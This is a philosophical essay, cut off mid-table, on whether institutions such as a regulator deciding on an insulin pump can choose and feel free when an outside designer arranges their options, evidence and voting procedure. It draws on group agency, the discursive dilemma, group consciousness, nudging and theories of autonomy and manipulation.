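# Whether institutions can feel free while another intelligence arranges their choices

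## What it means for an institution to choose, to be steered and to feel free

Regulators, courts, companies and army staffs decide through procedures. People draft options and gather evidence, members deliberate and vote, and a secretary records the reasons. Outsiders often do part of this work, and some of them want a particular result. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied how this affects freedom of choice, but mostly for individuals such as shoppers, patients and voters. Applying their questions to institutions takes some care, because it isn't obvious that an institution can choose, or feel anything about having chosen.

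In an invented case, a regulator with three commissioners has to decide whether to license a new insulin pump. It holds a two-day hearing. The commissioners read a briefing, question witnesses, argue and vote, and the minutes record an approval with reasons. Nobody bribes or threatens anyone, and every sentence in the briefing is true. But a single consultancy, which wants the pump on the market, drew up the list of options, wrote the briefing and proposed the order of the votes. If asked whether they decided freely, the commissioners will probably say yes.

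An institution here is an organised body with procedures for forming judgments and acting on them. A designer is a person, organisation or AI system, such as the consultancy, that arranges another's options, evidence or procedure with an outcome in mind. The commissioners' decision landscape is everything they faced when they decided, from the list of options to the test for "safe enough".

### Whether a regulator can choose anything

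Most of this literature starts from the account of institutional agency in Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015) restates it briefly. An agent is a system with beliefs (states whose function is to represent how things are), desires (states whose function is to represent how the system would like things to be) and a capacity to pursue its desires in line with its beliefs. An agent doesn't need a brain or any experience, so robots qualify as well as cats. A thermostat just about qualifies, though describing it as an agent adds little. The people who happen to be in a supermarket at noon don't qualify, because nothing organises them. Two people carrying a piano downstairs don't qualify either, because they act jointly but each has separate intentions. A court qualifies if it has rules that turn its members' votes into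 rulings and its rulings into action.

List takes this literally because social scientists do. Economists often predict well what a firm will do in a market by treating it as a single agent with goals, and List thinks we should by default accept that the things our best theories refer to exist.

A sceptic could still say that "the regulator believes the pump is safe" is shorthand for "most commissioners believe the pump is safe". The standard answer is the discursive dilemma. Suppose the statute requires the regulator to license a pump if and only if it works and is safe, and the commissioners judge as follows.

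| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | License it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commissioner 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Commissioner 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each commissioner's views are consistent, but the majority positions contradict one another. Two of the three commissioners think the pump works, two think it is safe, and two would refuse the licence that those two findings require. If the commissioners vote on the licence itself, the regulator refuses it, even though a majority accepts each premise. If they vote on the two premises and let the results decide the licence, the regulator grants it, although only one of its members would have done so.

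Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a case with the opposite structure, taken from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must order a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. The judges grant the retrial by two to one if they vote on it directly, but if they vote on each ground separately, they reject both by two to one and the appellant gets no retrial.

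List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, once an agenda contains two propositions and their conjunction, no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of views from the members, count the members equally, settle every proposition by the same function of the members' views on it, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A regulator that wants consistent findings must therefore give up one of the other requirements. If it uses majority voting, it will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and in that sense the judgment belongs to the regulator.

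It also means that somebody has to pick the procedure. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't determine which one to use. Members could debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. In the pump case, the consultancy picked the procedure by proposing separate votes on "does it work?" and "is it safe?".

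Some philosophers think this account credits groups with too much agency. Committee members can anticipate the outcome and vote strategically. Commissioner 2, who opposes the licence, could vote "no" on whether the pump works, and the licence would fail. The regulator would then "believe" that the pump doesn't work because of one member's strategic vote, and that belief makes little sense as anyone's considered view. These critics conclude that we should explain what groups do through their members and drop the idea of a group agent. They seem right that explaining the regulator's ruling requires looking at the commissioners too. But the regulator's judgment still matters, because the ruling binds the manufacturer and the regulator will base its next decision on it.

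Whether such an agent can choose *freely* is a further question. List (2025), in *Do group agents have free will?*, found very few in-depth discussions of it. The most extensive defence he knew of for the view that group agents have free will, by Kendy Hess in 2014, is compatibilist, meaning it holds that an agent can be free even if prior causes fix everything it does.

### Three things "the regulator feels free" could mean

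The claim that an institution experiences its choice as free could be about any of these:

- **Consciousness of its own.** There is something it is like to be the regulator, over and above what it is like to be each commissioner, and part of that is a feeling of freedom.
- **The members' sense of freedom.** The commissioners, acting in their roles, feel that the decision was theirs to make.
- **The self-account.** The institution describes its decision as free and its own, in minutes, published reasons, annual reports and audits.

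People easily switch between these meanings. A minister who tells parliament that "the agency is satisfied it acted independently" could be referring to the director's state of mind or to a sentence in the annual report, and almost certainly doesn't mean that the agency has feelings. Some philosophers do take that possibility seriously.

### Consciousness of its own

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues from two views held by materialists, who think minds are wholly physical. They think rabbits are conscious. They also think aliens who behaved much like us would be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours, since denying it would be prejudice in favor of life on Earth. But if a very different body can be conscious, it is hard to rule out one whose parts are scattered in space, as a country's are. And if a rabbit's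 modest intelligence is enough for consciousness, the country needn't be very clever.

In *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2012) listed features of the United States that he thought would count towards its being conscious if materialism is true. Its internal states respond to its environment, no outside user assigns them artificially, and it reports on and criticises itself. He left open whether to accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a good reason to keep materialism without the conclusion, or take the argument as grounds for distrusting this style of metaphysics altogether.

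Under Schwitzgebel's condition about outside users, a regulator would be a worse candidate for a mind if somebody could write beliefs straight into it. The consultancy in the pump case arranged the regulator's choices less directly, by choosing what it would respond to. The regulator then responded in its usual way.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) looked for a good reason to keep materialism while rejecting the conclusion that the country is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel (2016) replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, restating his claim that the country meets every plausible materialist criterion for consciousness, such as self-monitoring and complex internal information processing.

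List makes the most developed case against group experience. He separates experience from awareness, which he defines functionally: a system is aware of something if it holds an explicit belief about it which it can access and report. Groups have plenty of awareness in this sense, and List thinks we can ask literally what the FBI was aware of during an investigation. Experience is the felt side, such as the painfulness of pain, and we can't obviously tell from a full description of a system's functions whether it has any. Inferring experience from function requires what List calls a bridge principle, a rule that specifies which functional properties go with experience.

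Whether groups have experience then depends on which principle is right. If all agents have experience, regulators do, and perhaps thermostats do too. If experience requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, some groups would have it and many animals would not, which List finds implausible. A principle that ties experience to living brains excludes groups without much explanation. Under global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when a central exchange gathers information and broadcasts it to specialised parts. A group with a good enough exchange would then be conscious, but List suspects that the theory captures only awareness.

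He puts most weight on integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's proposal that experience goes with the degree to which a physical system resists division into independent parts. In the simplified version that List borrows from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one splits the system into parts $A$ and $B$, holds the present state of $A$ fixed, sets $B$ at random, and measures how uncertain the next state of $A$ becomes:

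$$EI(B \to A) = H(Y_A \mid X_A)$$

Here $X_A$ is the present state of $A$, $Y_A$ is its next state, and $H$ is Shannon's entropy, in bits. We do the same calculation in the other direction and add the two results. For each split, we then divide this sum by the size of the smaller part, so that lopsided splits aren't favored merely because one part is small. The system's integration, $\Phi$, is the undivided sum at the split where the divided sum is smallest. $\Phi$ is 0 for two switches that each flip only themselves, and 2 bits, one in each direction, for two switches that each copy the other.

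List gives three reasons to expect a low $\Phi$ in real institutions. Departments in large organisations depend far more on their own internal workings than on each other. Even on the governing board, if half the members began to behave at random, the rest would carry on in a fairly orderly way. And most of the information processing happens inside individual heads, while the links between them add rather little. He expects $\Phi$ to be well below that of a mouse's brain. Tononi's theory also includes an exclusion postulate, which places consciousness only at the level of a nested system where integration peaks. For a committee, that level would be the individual member. Schwitzgebel knows this argument and rejects the postulate.

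List presents the argument as conditional on a controversial theory, and nobody has calculated $\Phi$ for an institution, a calculation that Aaronson suspects is intractable in general. List needs only the weaker claim that high integration is necessary for rich experience. This helps him because Aaronson's counterexample, a number-crunching system with very high $\Phi$ and no plausible claim to a mind, challenges only the claim that high integration is sufficient. List's reasons look strongest for a ministry of thousands and weaker for a small committee whose members answer one another all day. *What it might be like to be a group agent* challenges him on a similar point, arguing that groups could in principle have the required integration, though their consciousness would probably differ a lot from the individual experiences that give rise to it.

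Ordinary intuition doesn't settle the disagreement. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how natural they found sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corp. Sentences about what the company intended, wanted or believed averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while sentences about what it felt or experienced averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. The experience item about a "sudden urge" to advertise on the internet scored higher than the researchers expected. In a rerun, it averaged 2.9 with the word "experiencing" and 3.9 with "feeling". Other researchers found the same pattern in Hong Kong, with a smaller gap between groups and individuals than among Americans.

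Sytsma and Machery object that the comparison is unfair because companies and people differ in organisation and behaviour as well as in what they are made of, and any of those differences could explain the ratings. They want experiments in which the two entities are described as functionally equivalent. In their own data, they found no significant difference between how acceptable people judged "Microsoft is feeling depressed" and "Microsoft is depressed". Experiments with stricter designs have not reproduced the original result. Even if they had, the ratings would show how people talk about companies, and people could be wrong about companies.

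Another position lies between a group mind and a mere set of individual minds. Writers on shared intention often say that people who act together need a "sense of 'us'". Schmid, in *Plural self-awareness*, denies that the community is the content or object of this sense. He compares it to the self-awareness each of us has before any reflection. I don't have to think *about* myself to be aware that a headache is mine. Schmid holds that members can be self-aware in the plural in the same unreflective way, and, as Zahavi summarises him, that this constitutes a common mind just as singular self-awareness constitutes an individual one. Zahavi examines this claim critically in *Collective intentionality and plural pre-reflective self-awareness*. If Schmid is right, "we decided this freely" could be a basic experience that the commissioners have together, without any of them having to infer it.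 But the experience would still be one the members have, so for practical purposes it belongs with their sense of freedom.

### What remains if institutions feel nothing

If List is right that a regulator has no conscious experience, steering it cannot hurt its feelings. List and Pettit hold that group agents should answer for what they do, but that their rights are justified only by what those rights do for individual people. On that view, if the consultancy wronged anyone, it wronged the patients, the manufacturer's competitors, the public, and perhaps the commissioners.

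The rest of the question remains, because commissioners certainly have experiences and regulators certainly produce self-accounts. A self-account can plausibly be attributed to the institution itself, since List sees no barrier to organising a group so that it forms beliefs about its own beliefs. A regulator whose procedures include a review of its own independence, and which acts on the result, is aware of itself in the functional sense, whether or not it feels anything. List also notes that this awareness has limits. Institutions perceive through their members and procedures, which pick up some features of the world and miss others, as human ears miss very high sounds. A regulator that keeps no record of who proposed the order of votes can't be aware that the consultancy proposed it.

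The members' sense of freedom can also conflict with the self-account, for the same reason that majorities can conflict with each other. Suppose the commissioners agree that they decided freely if and only if they had real alternatives and a fair briefing. Commissioner 1 thinks they had both. Commissioner 2 thinks the alternatives were real but the briefing was slanted. Commissioner 3 thinks the briefing was fair but the alternatives were a sham. If they write their report by taking the two points in turn, they will find a majority for each and report that the regulator decided freely, even though two of the three believe that it didn't.

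The minutes of a meeting may not reflect what members felt, since a secretary usually drafts them, or in some organisations a consultant. A commissioner can also feel constrained by the rules of procedure while the commission as a whole has wide discretion, or feel entirely free in a commission whose agenda somebody else controls. So when someone says an institution feels free, it helps to know who reported the feeling and whether they were describing themselves or the institution.

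### Asking agencies how free they are

Political scientists have long collected such reports, because since the 1980s governments have moved many tasks from ministries to agencies that are supposed to act independently. They distinguish the *formal* independence an agency is granted by its founding statute from the *de facto* independence it has in practice. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* defines political independence as the degree to which an agency makes its day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians or regard for their preferences. The inclusion of preferences matters because an agency can guess what the minister wants and do it without the minister ever interfering.

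Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared the two kinds of independence using fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency two scores from 0 to 1, one for how fully it belongs to the set of formally independent agencies and one for how fully it belongs to the set of agencies independent in practice. Formal independence is necessary for independence in practice if no agency scores higher in practice than on paper, and sufficient if no agency scores higher on paper than in practice. An agency with 0.3 on paper and 0.8 in practice is therefore evidence against necessity, and one with 0.9 on paper and 0.4 in practice is evidence against sufficiency. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, conclude from the research that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for agencies to be independent in practice, whether from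 politicians or from the industries they regulate.

A Dutch survey came closer to measuring how free agencies think they are. In May and June 2006 researchers sent a web questionnaire to 574 public bodies, and 219 answered. The bodies fell into four legal types, from least to most autonomous in law: contract agencies, for whose decisions the minister is fully accountable; independent administrative bodies; entities with a statutory task, such as universities and museums; and government foundations. Respondents reported whether their organisation could choose its own target groups and policy instruments, whether it took part in making policy, and whether it could do things like borrow money or set its own tariffs. They also rated the influence of ten outside actors, from parliament to the media, on a scale from 1 (none) to 3 (large).

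Legal status was a poor guide to the answers. Contract agencies reported more involvement in policymaking than foundations did, and independent administrative bodies reported the most. The bodies most involved in policymaking also reported more influence from their minister. Average outside influence was lowest for the independent administrative bodies, at 1.81, compared with 2.07 for the entities with a statutory task, which have more autonomy in law. Most of the differences in influence between the legal types were not statistically significant, and some questions drew only about a hundred answers, so the safe conclusion is only that one can't infer an agency's reported freedom from its legal status.

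The survey's measure of "de facto autonomy" captures perceived autonomy, the chooser's own sense or report that its decisions are free and its own. Directors filled in 46% of the questionnaires, and an assistant or the secretary to the board filled in another 23%. Respondents could rate only the influence they had noticed. Consultants were among the ten actors they rated, and bodies that reported more influence from consultants tended to report less freedom over target groups and instruments. The regulator in the pump case would quite possibly have rated its consultancy's influence as 1.

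Later studies are much larger but have not closed this gap. *Explaining variation in perceived managerial autonomy and direct politicization* (2018) draws on several thousand top managers in the central governments of 15 European countries, but it too measures perceptions of autonomy and political interference. Caughey et al. (2019) note that scholars still disagree about how to define or measure bureaucratic autonomy. Some equate it with the discretion a principal leaves to an agent. Historians of particular agencies stress reputation, networks and the ability to change what other actors want, which would make an agency autonomous partly through its skill at influencing others.

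### What a designer can arrange, and how to measure the result

An institution's own report is not enough to show whether anyone steered it. In the pump case, the consultancy could arrange four things.

1. **The options.** The commissioners could license the pump or refuse it. A one-year trial in ten hospitals, which all three might have preferred, was not on the list.
2. **Their order and defaults.** The consultancy decided which question came first, whether the votes were on premises or on the conclusion, and what would happen if the commissioners failed to agree. Together with the wording of the options, these make up the choice architecture. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that aims to alter behaviour without forbidding anything or changing incentives much.
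3. **The evidence.** A briefing can be true throughout and still favour one side, through the choice of studies, experts and comparisons. The information in a decision landscape, together with its sources, is the evidence environment.
4. **The standards of judgment.** "Safe" could mean safer than the pumps already on sale, or safer than injections, or fewer than one failure in a million hours. Whoever sets the test may not need to touch the evidence.

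A designer who arranges all four may still achieve nothing, if the institution would have decided the same way regardless. The steering effect measures what the designer achieves. It is how much more often the institution picks an option when the designer favours it than when the designer favours the alternative, with the facts unchanged:

$$S = P(A \text{ chosen} \mid \text{designer favours } A) - P(A \text{ chosen} \mid \text{designer favours } B)$$

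Suppose the regulator could hear the same 100 licence applications twice, with no memory of the first hearing. If it approves 70 when the designer wants approvals and 40 when the designer wants refusals, the steering effect is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A value of 0 means the designer's wishes don't change the overall approval rate, and 1 means the designer always gets its way.

The formula separates influence from luck. If the regulator approves 95 applications out of 100 whatever the designer wants, a designer who favours approval will look powerful but have a steering effect of zero. The figure of 0.30 is a net effect. It could describe a regulator that follows the designer in 30 cases and ignores it in the other 70, or one that follows the designer in 60 cases and, out of suspicion, does the opposite in 30. Nobody can measure the effect from a single decision, because nobody can observe the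 hearing that the other designer would have arranged. Measuring it requires experiments, or many comparable cases in which the designer's preference varied for reasons unrelated to the merits.

A large steering effect also doesn't show that anything went wrong, because a good barrister has one. The size of the effect alone is not enough to establish whether the designer manipulated the institution (philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation), or took over the real authority and left it only the formal right to decide. It is also not enough to establish whether a designer who could steer the institution, but never does, has already made it less free.

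### Four combinations

An institution can feel free or not, and be steered or not, in any combination, which gives four situations. "Feels free" here can refer to the commissioners or to the self-account, and "steered" means the steering effect is well above zero for decisions of this kind.

| | Nobody steers the regulator | A designer steers the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **It feels free** | The regulator's own staff draft the options from several independent sources, and the commissioners are content with how they decided. | The original pump case, if a consultancy with the opposite aim would have obtained a refusal. |
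| **It feels unfree** | A newspaper claims that the manufacturer runs the regulator. The commissioners half believe it, but the manufacturer's wishes make no difference to the rulings. | The commissioners notice that the hospital trial is missing from the options, protest, and vote under a deadline on the options they have. |

A regulator can feel unfree even when nobody is steering it. For example, an institution may think someone is steering it when it is only constrained by a strict statute or overwhelming evidence.

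How strongly a feeling of freedom suggests that an institution is unsteered depends on how often steered and unsteered institutions each feel free. Suppose 90 out of 100 unsteered regulators feel free, and so do 85 out of 100 steered ones. Someone who thought a regulator was equally likely to be steered or unsteered, and then learned that it felt free, should put the chance that it was unsteered at 51%. If only 20 of the steered regulators felt free, that chance would be 82%.

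## The view that a choice made for sound reasons is free, whoever arranged it

Many economists and philosophers would say that the pump regulator decided freely. The commissioners weighed relevant evidence and voted without being threatened, and they would have refused the licence if the evidence had pointed the other way. On this view, freedom depends on how a chooser gets from the options and evidence to a decision, regardless of who supplied the options and evidence. The consultancy may have behaved badly, but that alone doesn't make its client unfree.

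The view rests partly on compatibilist accounts of what makes an action free, and partly on the claim about choice architecture that somebody or something always arranges our choices.

### Why some arrangement is unavoidable

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put the food in some order, and could pick the one she thinks will leave customers best off, a random one, the one that will make them as obese as possible, or the one that gives them what they would have chosen on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt anyone would defend the random order or the fattening one. The last policy sounds respectful, but if the order determines what customers take, there may be nothing they would have chosen "on their own".

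Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend that a cafeteria arrange its food in the order that leaves customers best off, and they call the general approach libertarian paternalism. The planner steers people towards what is good for them, which is paternalistic, but leaves them free to opt out, ideally with almost no effort or expense.

Their main target was the blanket rejection of paternalism. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, applies the same idea to agency, arguing that nudges leave it intact because people can still choose otherwise, and because they always exercise agency within some choice architecture. As an argument about freedom, it runs roughly like this:

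1. Whenever people choose, the options come in some order, under some description, and something happens if nobody acts.
2. These features influence what people choose.
3. People sometimes choose freely.
4. So a choice can be free even though its arrangement influenced it.

The obvious way to resist premise 1 is to look for a neutral arrangement. For example, an employer could abolish the default in its pension plan by making every employee tick "yes" or "no". Sunstein and Thaler reply that compulsory choice is another arrangement, which many employees would prefer to avoid and which changes how many enrol. The employer could instead set the default to whatever most employees want, but that works only if what they want doesn't depend on the default. Sunstein and Thaler cite a study in which initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when enrolment became automatic.

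Premise 2 needs more support, because Sunstein and Thaler claim only that people lack settled preferences "across a certain domain". Outside that domain, defaults have less influence. No default would lead most workers to save 99% of their income, for example. So a critic could accept every example and say that we choose freely only where the arrangement makes no difference. The defender has to reply that this would make freedom implausibly rare, since it would exclude most ordinary decisions about food, insurance and pensions.

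Premise 1 looks even safer for institutions than for shoppers. A regulator has to use some voting procedure, and as the discursive dilemma shows, the procedure can determine the ruling. Premise 2 may be weaker, because a regulator has a statute and precedents, which work somewhat like settled preferences. But if the statute requires a pump to be "safe enough" without giving a number, much still depends on the arrangement.

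This conclusion rules out only the claim that influence from an arrangement is *enough* to remove freedom. It leaves open whether some arrangements do. Sunstein (2015) accepts something similar in *The Ethics of Nudging*. He thinks it is pointless to object to nudging in general, because even the weather nudges people, but reasonable to object to particular nudges. A critic writing in Cato Unbound adds that people tend to accept whatever description of a situation they encounter first, and that "paternalism is inevitable" is one such description.

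### Acting on motives one endorses

Compatibilists need a way to tell free actions from unfree ones that doesn't require free actions to lack causes. Harry Frankfurt proposed one in 1971. People have desires, and also second-order desires about which desires should move them. In his view, someone acts of her own free will when she acts on a desire that she wants to act on, so an addict who takes a drug while wishing that the craving wouldn't move him doesn't act freely.

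A regulator can have something close to second-order desires. For example, its guidelines might require it to act on concern for patients and to ignore manufacturers' profits. On Frankfurt's account, the regulator's choice is no less free because a different briefing would have led it to refuse the pump. It acted on concern for patients, wanted to act on that concern, and would have acted on the same concern if it had refused. The consultancy changed the regulator's beliefs about pumps but not its motives.

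*The Concept of Autonomy* (Gerald Dworkin, 1981) gives a related account with a less certain result. Dworkin holds that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the *influences* that motivate him, and that the process of identification must itself meet certain procedural constraints. The consultancy's choice of studies was one of the influences on the regulator. Some commissions, on learning of it, would say that they knew the consultancy wanted approval and had allowed for that, while others would reopen the hearing. The commissioners' satisfaction on the day of the vote doesn't show how they would respond, because nobody had told them about the consultancy's choice.

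### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that an agent is morally responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. To test for responsiveness, we hold the mechanism fixed and imagine cases with different reasons for acting. Across these cases, the agent must recognise reasons to do otherwise in an intelligible pattern, and must act on such a reason in at least one. A mechanism becomes the agent's own when the agent takes responsibility for acting on it.

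If the mechanism is the hearing, the pump regulator easily passes Fischer and Ravizza's test, because it would have refused the licence if the briefing had reported many leaking pumps. A designer can steer an institution through evidence only if the institution responds to evidence. A regulator that licensed every pump whatever it read could not be steered by the consultancy's briefing, but it would also fail the test. So the fact that the regulator would have decided otherwise on different evidence counts in favour of its freedom, though it sounds at first like an admission that somebody controlled it.

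The result depends heavily on what we count as part of the mechanism. Suppose the pump has a rare lethal fault, and the consultancy would leave any study of the fault out of the briefing. The hearing would respond to such a study if it received one, but the consultancy and the hearing together would not respond to the fault. A defender can insist on counting only the hearing, because the regulator acts through it and the consultancy is an outsider. But a regulator that always relies on one consultancy has arguably made it part of how it decides. Fischer and Ravizza designed the test for individuals, and it is easier to say where a person's deliberation ends than where a regulator's does.

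### Nobody gathers all their own facts

The defender also argues for the narrow boundary on practical grounds. A commissioner who reads 40 pages an hour would need 2,500 hours, more than a working year, to read a 100,000-page file behind an application. Commissioners can't run the trials or inspect the factories themselves either. Somebody has to select what they see, and an institution that refused to depend on other people's selection could decide almost nothing. If this dependence removed freedom, large institutions would be less free than small ones simply because they divide their work.

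The economist Robert Sugden objected to Sunstein's claim that a satnav is paternalistic. He grouped satnavs with road atlases, car mechanics and chefs as expertise that people hire voluntarily, and argued that a concept covering all of it loses any useful meaning. His examples also help show when depending on others is harmless. A satnav can choose every turn without making the driver less free, because its expertise is used to reach the driver's destination. If it took a longer route past shops that had paid its maker, the driver would still be following its instructions voluntarily, but most of us would be less comfortable with that.

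So the division of labour shows that people can depend on somebody else's selection and still decide freely, but not that this remains true when the person selecting has different aims. The pump regulator's own staff might also have cut 100,000 pages to 50, but they would have been trying to serve the regulator's purposes.

### "As judged by themselves", and what counts as manipulation

Defenders of nudging restrict what a designer may aim at. Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes three situations. In the first, people already know what they want and need help getting it, like a forgetful heart patient whose doctor texts him reminders to take his medicine. In the second, people have a self-control problem and know it. In the third, the nudge creates or alters the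 preference by which the chooser then judges the result.

The standard transfers fairly well to institutions in the first two situations. A regulator that has fallen behind on inspections may welcome automatic reminders. One that knows it gives in to late lobbying may welcome a rule that closes submissions a week before the hearing. In both cases, the regulator had the aim before anyone nudged it.

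The standard concerns welfare, so it doesn't test whether a choice is free. Sunstein treats manipulation separately. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he proposes that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering minor influences such as a cheerful tone of voice. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he refers instead to influence that doesn't *respect* that capacity.

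A true but slanted briefing from the consultancy could count as manipulation on Sunstein's account, even though the commissioners reflected for two days. Sunstein also describes proper persuasion as giving people facts and reasons in a sufficiently fair and neutral way, and he allows that true information can manipulate. One of his examples is telling people that their risk of dying of heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Another is a disclosure that focuses attention on one of many aspects of a situation.

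Sunstein, a leading defender of nudging, also says that the test is objective. It depends on whether the influence in fact engaged the chooser's deliberative capacities sufficiently, and the chooser's own belief doesn't settle that. So he doesn't treat a sense of having decided freely as proof.

### When the arrangement produces the endorsement

All of these accounts rely to some degree on the chooser's own judgment, which an arrangement can shape. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference like the fox's adaptive, because it has adjusted to what he can get without his intending or noticing it. The commissioners never saw the option of a one-year trial in ten hospitals. If they now say that trials are a waste of time, they may have judged the matter on its merits, or they may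 have come to prefer the options they had.

Sunstein's own examples raise the difficulty more sharply. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap "Bronze" health plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it. In a parallel world, the employer enrols her in the expensive "Gold" plan, and she prefers that. Thomas, who is seriously ill, follows his doctor's advice whether the doctor recommends an operation or advises against it, in each case by stressing what he could lose by choosing otherwise. Mary and Thomas approve of the result either way. Sunstein concedes that the designer can't use their approval to decide which way to steer them, and that there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into what would make them better off. He still thinks the standard is useful because it rules out arrangements that people would dislike afterwards.

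Sugden doubts that it does even this much. Suppose that, shortly before the operation, Thomas visits a medical website that stresses the risks. He may now wish he had declined. His approval depended on the doctor's framing, and a different framing could change it. If people judge differently in different contexts, we can't use their judgments to decide which context is the right one to judge in. An institution has the same problem if it reviews its decisions using the same files it relied on to make them.

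Dworkin's procedural constraints are meant to deal with this. His condition of procedural independence rules out influences on a person's identification with her motives that make the process "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Frankfurt's account has no such condition, since it depends on how a person's desires fit together at the time of action. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) presents these structural and procedural accounts as different responses to a regress. If a desire is mine only when a second-order desire endorses it, we can ask what makes the second-order desire mine, and so on.

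Procedural independence gives a plausible verdict on Mary, but it is hard to state without assuming the answer. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, reflection must be free from manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, among other things, and such a theory must spell out what these conditions are. If we want to know whether the consultancy's briefing made the regulator less free, it doesn't help much to hear that it did if the briefing was manipulative. Vice goes further, arguing that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy.

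Strengthening the endorsement may not help either. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better snacks of about the same price by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. Parmer thinks this can be a sensible rule, and the customers can abandon it whenever they see a reason to. They reason well and may fully endorse their motive, yet they leave with the worse snack because the grocer wanted them to. The more wholeheartedly they endorse the motive, the better his plan works, because they have no interest in reconsidering. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves their ability to guide themselves intact and uses it to undermine their autonomy in other respects. A conscientious regulator that licenses the first adequate pump it sees could be steered in the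 same way.

### When someone arranges the choice on purpose

The unavoidability argument applies equally to the consultancy, the weather and a badly organised filing cabinet. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to this in their 2010 essay *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They grant that nudges barely affect freedom in the narrow sense of which alternatives people can choose. But they think that pushing people by means other than rational persuasion reduces their autonomy, meaning people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation.

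Hausman and Welch compare a law that punishes drivers who don't wear seat belts with a hypothetical subliminal message, flashed during television programmes, that makes people brush their teeth. The driver resents the law but still makes her own choice from fewer options. The viewer keeps all his options but loses some control over how he decides. Hausman and Welch therefore think that shaping choices can threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than open coercion does, though they accept the seat-belt law.

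They also accept much of the unavoidability argument. If nobody can avoid shaping a choice, shaping it must be permissible, and the choice is arguably no less the chooser's own if similar biases would have affected her anyway. But even if those biases would have been just as strong, deliberate shaping is different because it "imposes the will of one agent on another".

In defense of nudging, Neil Levy argues, as Parmer reports, that nudges address our reasoning because they make considerations salient and dispose us to respond as those considerations deserve. That describes a reminder about overdue inspections well but the grocer badly, and Parmer notes that a tobacco advertisement can make it salient that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Another possible defense is that rational persuasion is never pure, since a smile or an air of authority often helps to persuade.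 Hausman and Welch reply that trying to persuade someone with facts and valid arguments is still very different from trying to exploit her inattention.

The best answer is probably that arranging someone's choice can be wrong without making them less free. Whether the consultancy or a coin toss puts a given question first, the commissioners hear the same arguments in the same order and vote the same way. It is hard to see how they could be freer in one case than in the other. The consultancy's motives might still make it blameworthy, just as it is wrong to trip someone on purpose even if they would have fallen the same way over a loose paving stone.

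This seems right about a single vote, but much less so about a series. Suppose the regulator approves 60 of every 100 borderline pumps when "approve" comes first on the list and 40 when "refuse" does. If the secretary tosses a coin to set the order, the regulator approves about 50. If the consultancy sets the order, the regulator approves 60 when the consultancy favours approval and 40 when it favours refusal, which is a steering effect of 0.20. The order influences individual votes just as strongly in both cases, but under the coin toss nobody's wishes affect the total. This is a reason to take random ordering more seriously for a regulator, although Sunstein and Thaler dismissed it for the cafeteria. Some American states already rotate candidates' names on ballot papers.

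The defender can still say that each vote was free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that some philosophers use "freedom" for particular acts and "autonomy" for a person's general condition. On that usage, each of the regulator's votes could be free while the regulator as a whole lacked autonomy. For a body that rules on hundreds of applications, its overall autonomy seems to matter more.

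### Evidence that would embarrass the view

If sound reasons make a choice free, free choices should mostly follow the relevant facts. The view would be weakened if an institution's choices changed with the designer's aim while those facts stayed the same, and the institution still recorded good reasons and felt free each time. Some results of this kind would weaken it more than others. In the invented figures below, a panel with access to the full files has sorted the pumps into three groups, and two regulators each hear 100 applications from each group under each designer.

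| Approvals out of 100 | Regulator X, designer wants approval | Regulator X, designer wants refusal | Regulator Y, designer wants approval | Regulator Y, designer wants refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe pumps | 98 | 97 | 95 | 40 |
| Borderline pumps | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
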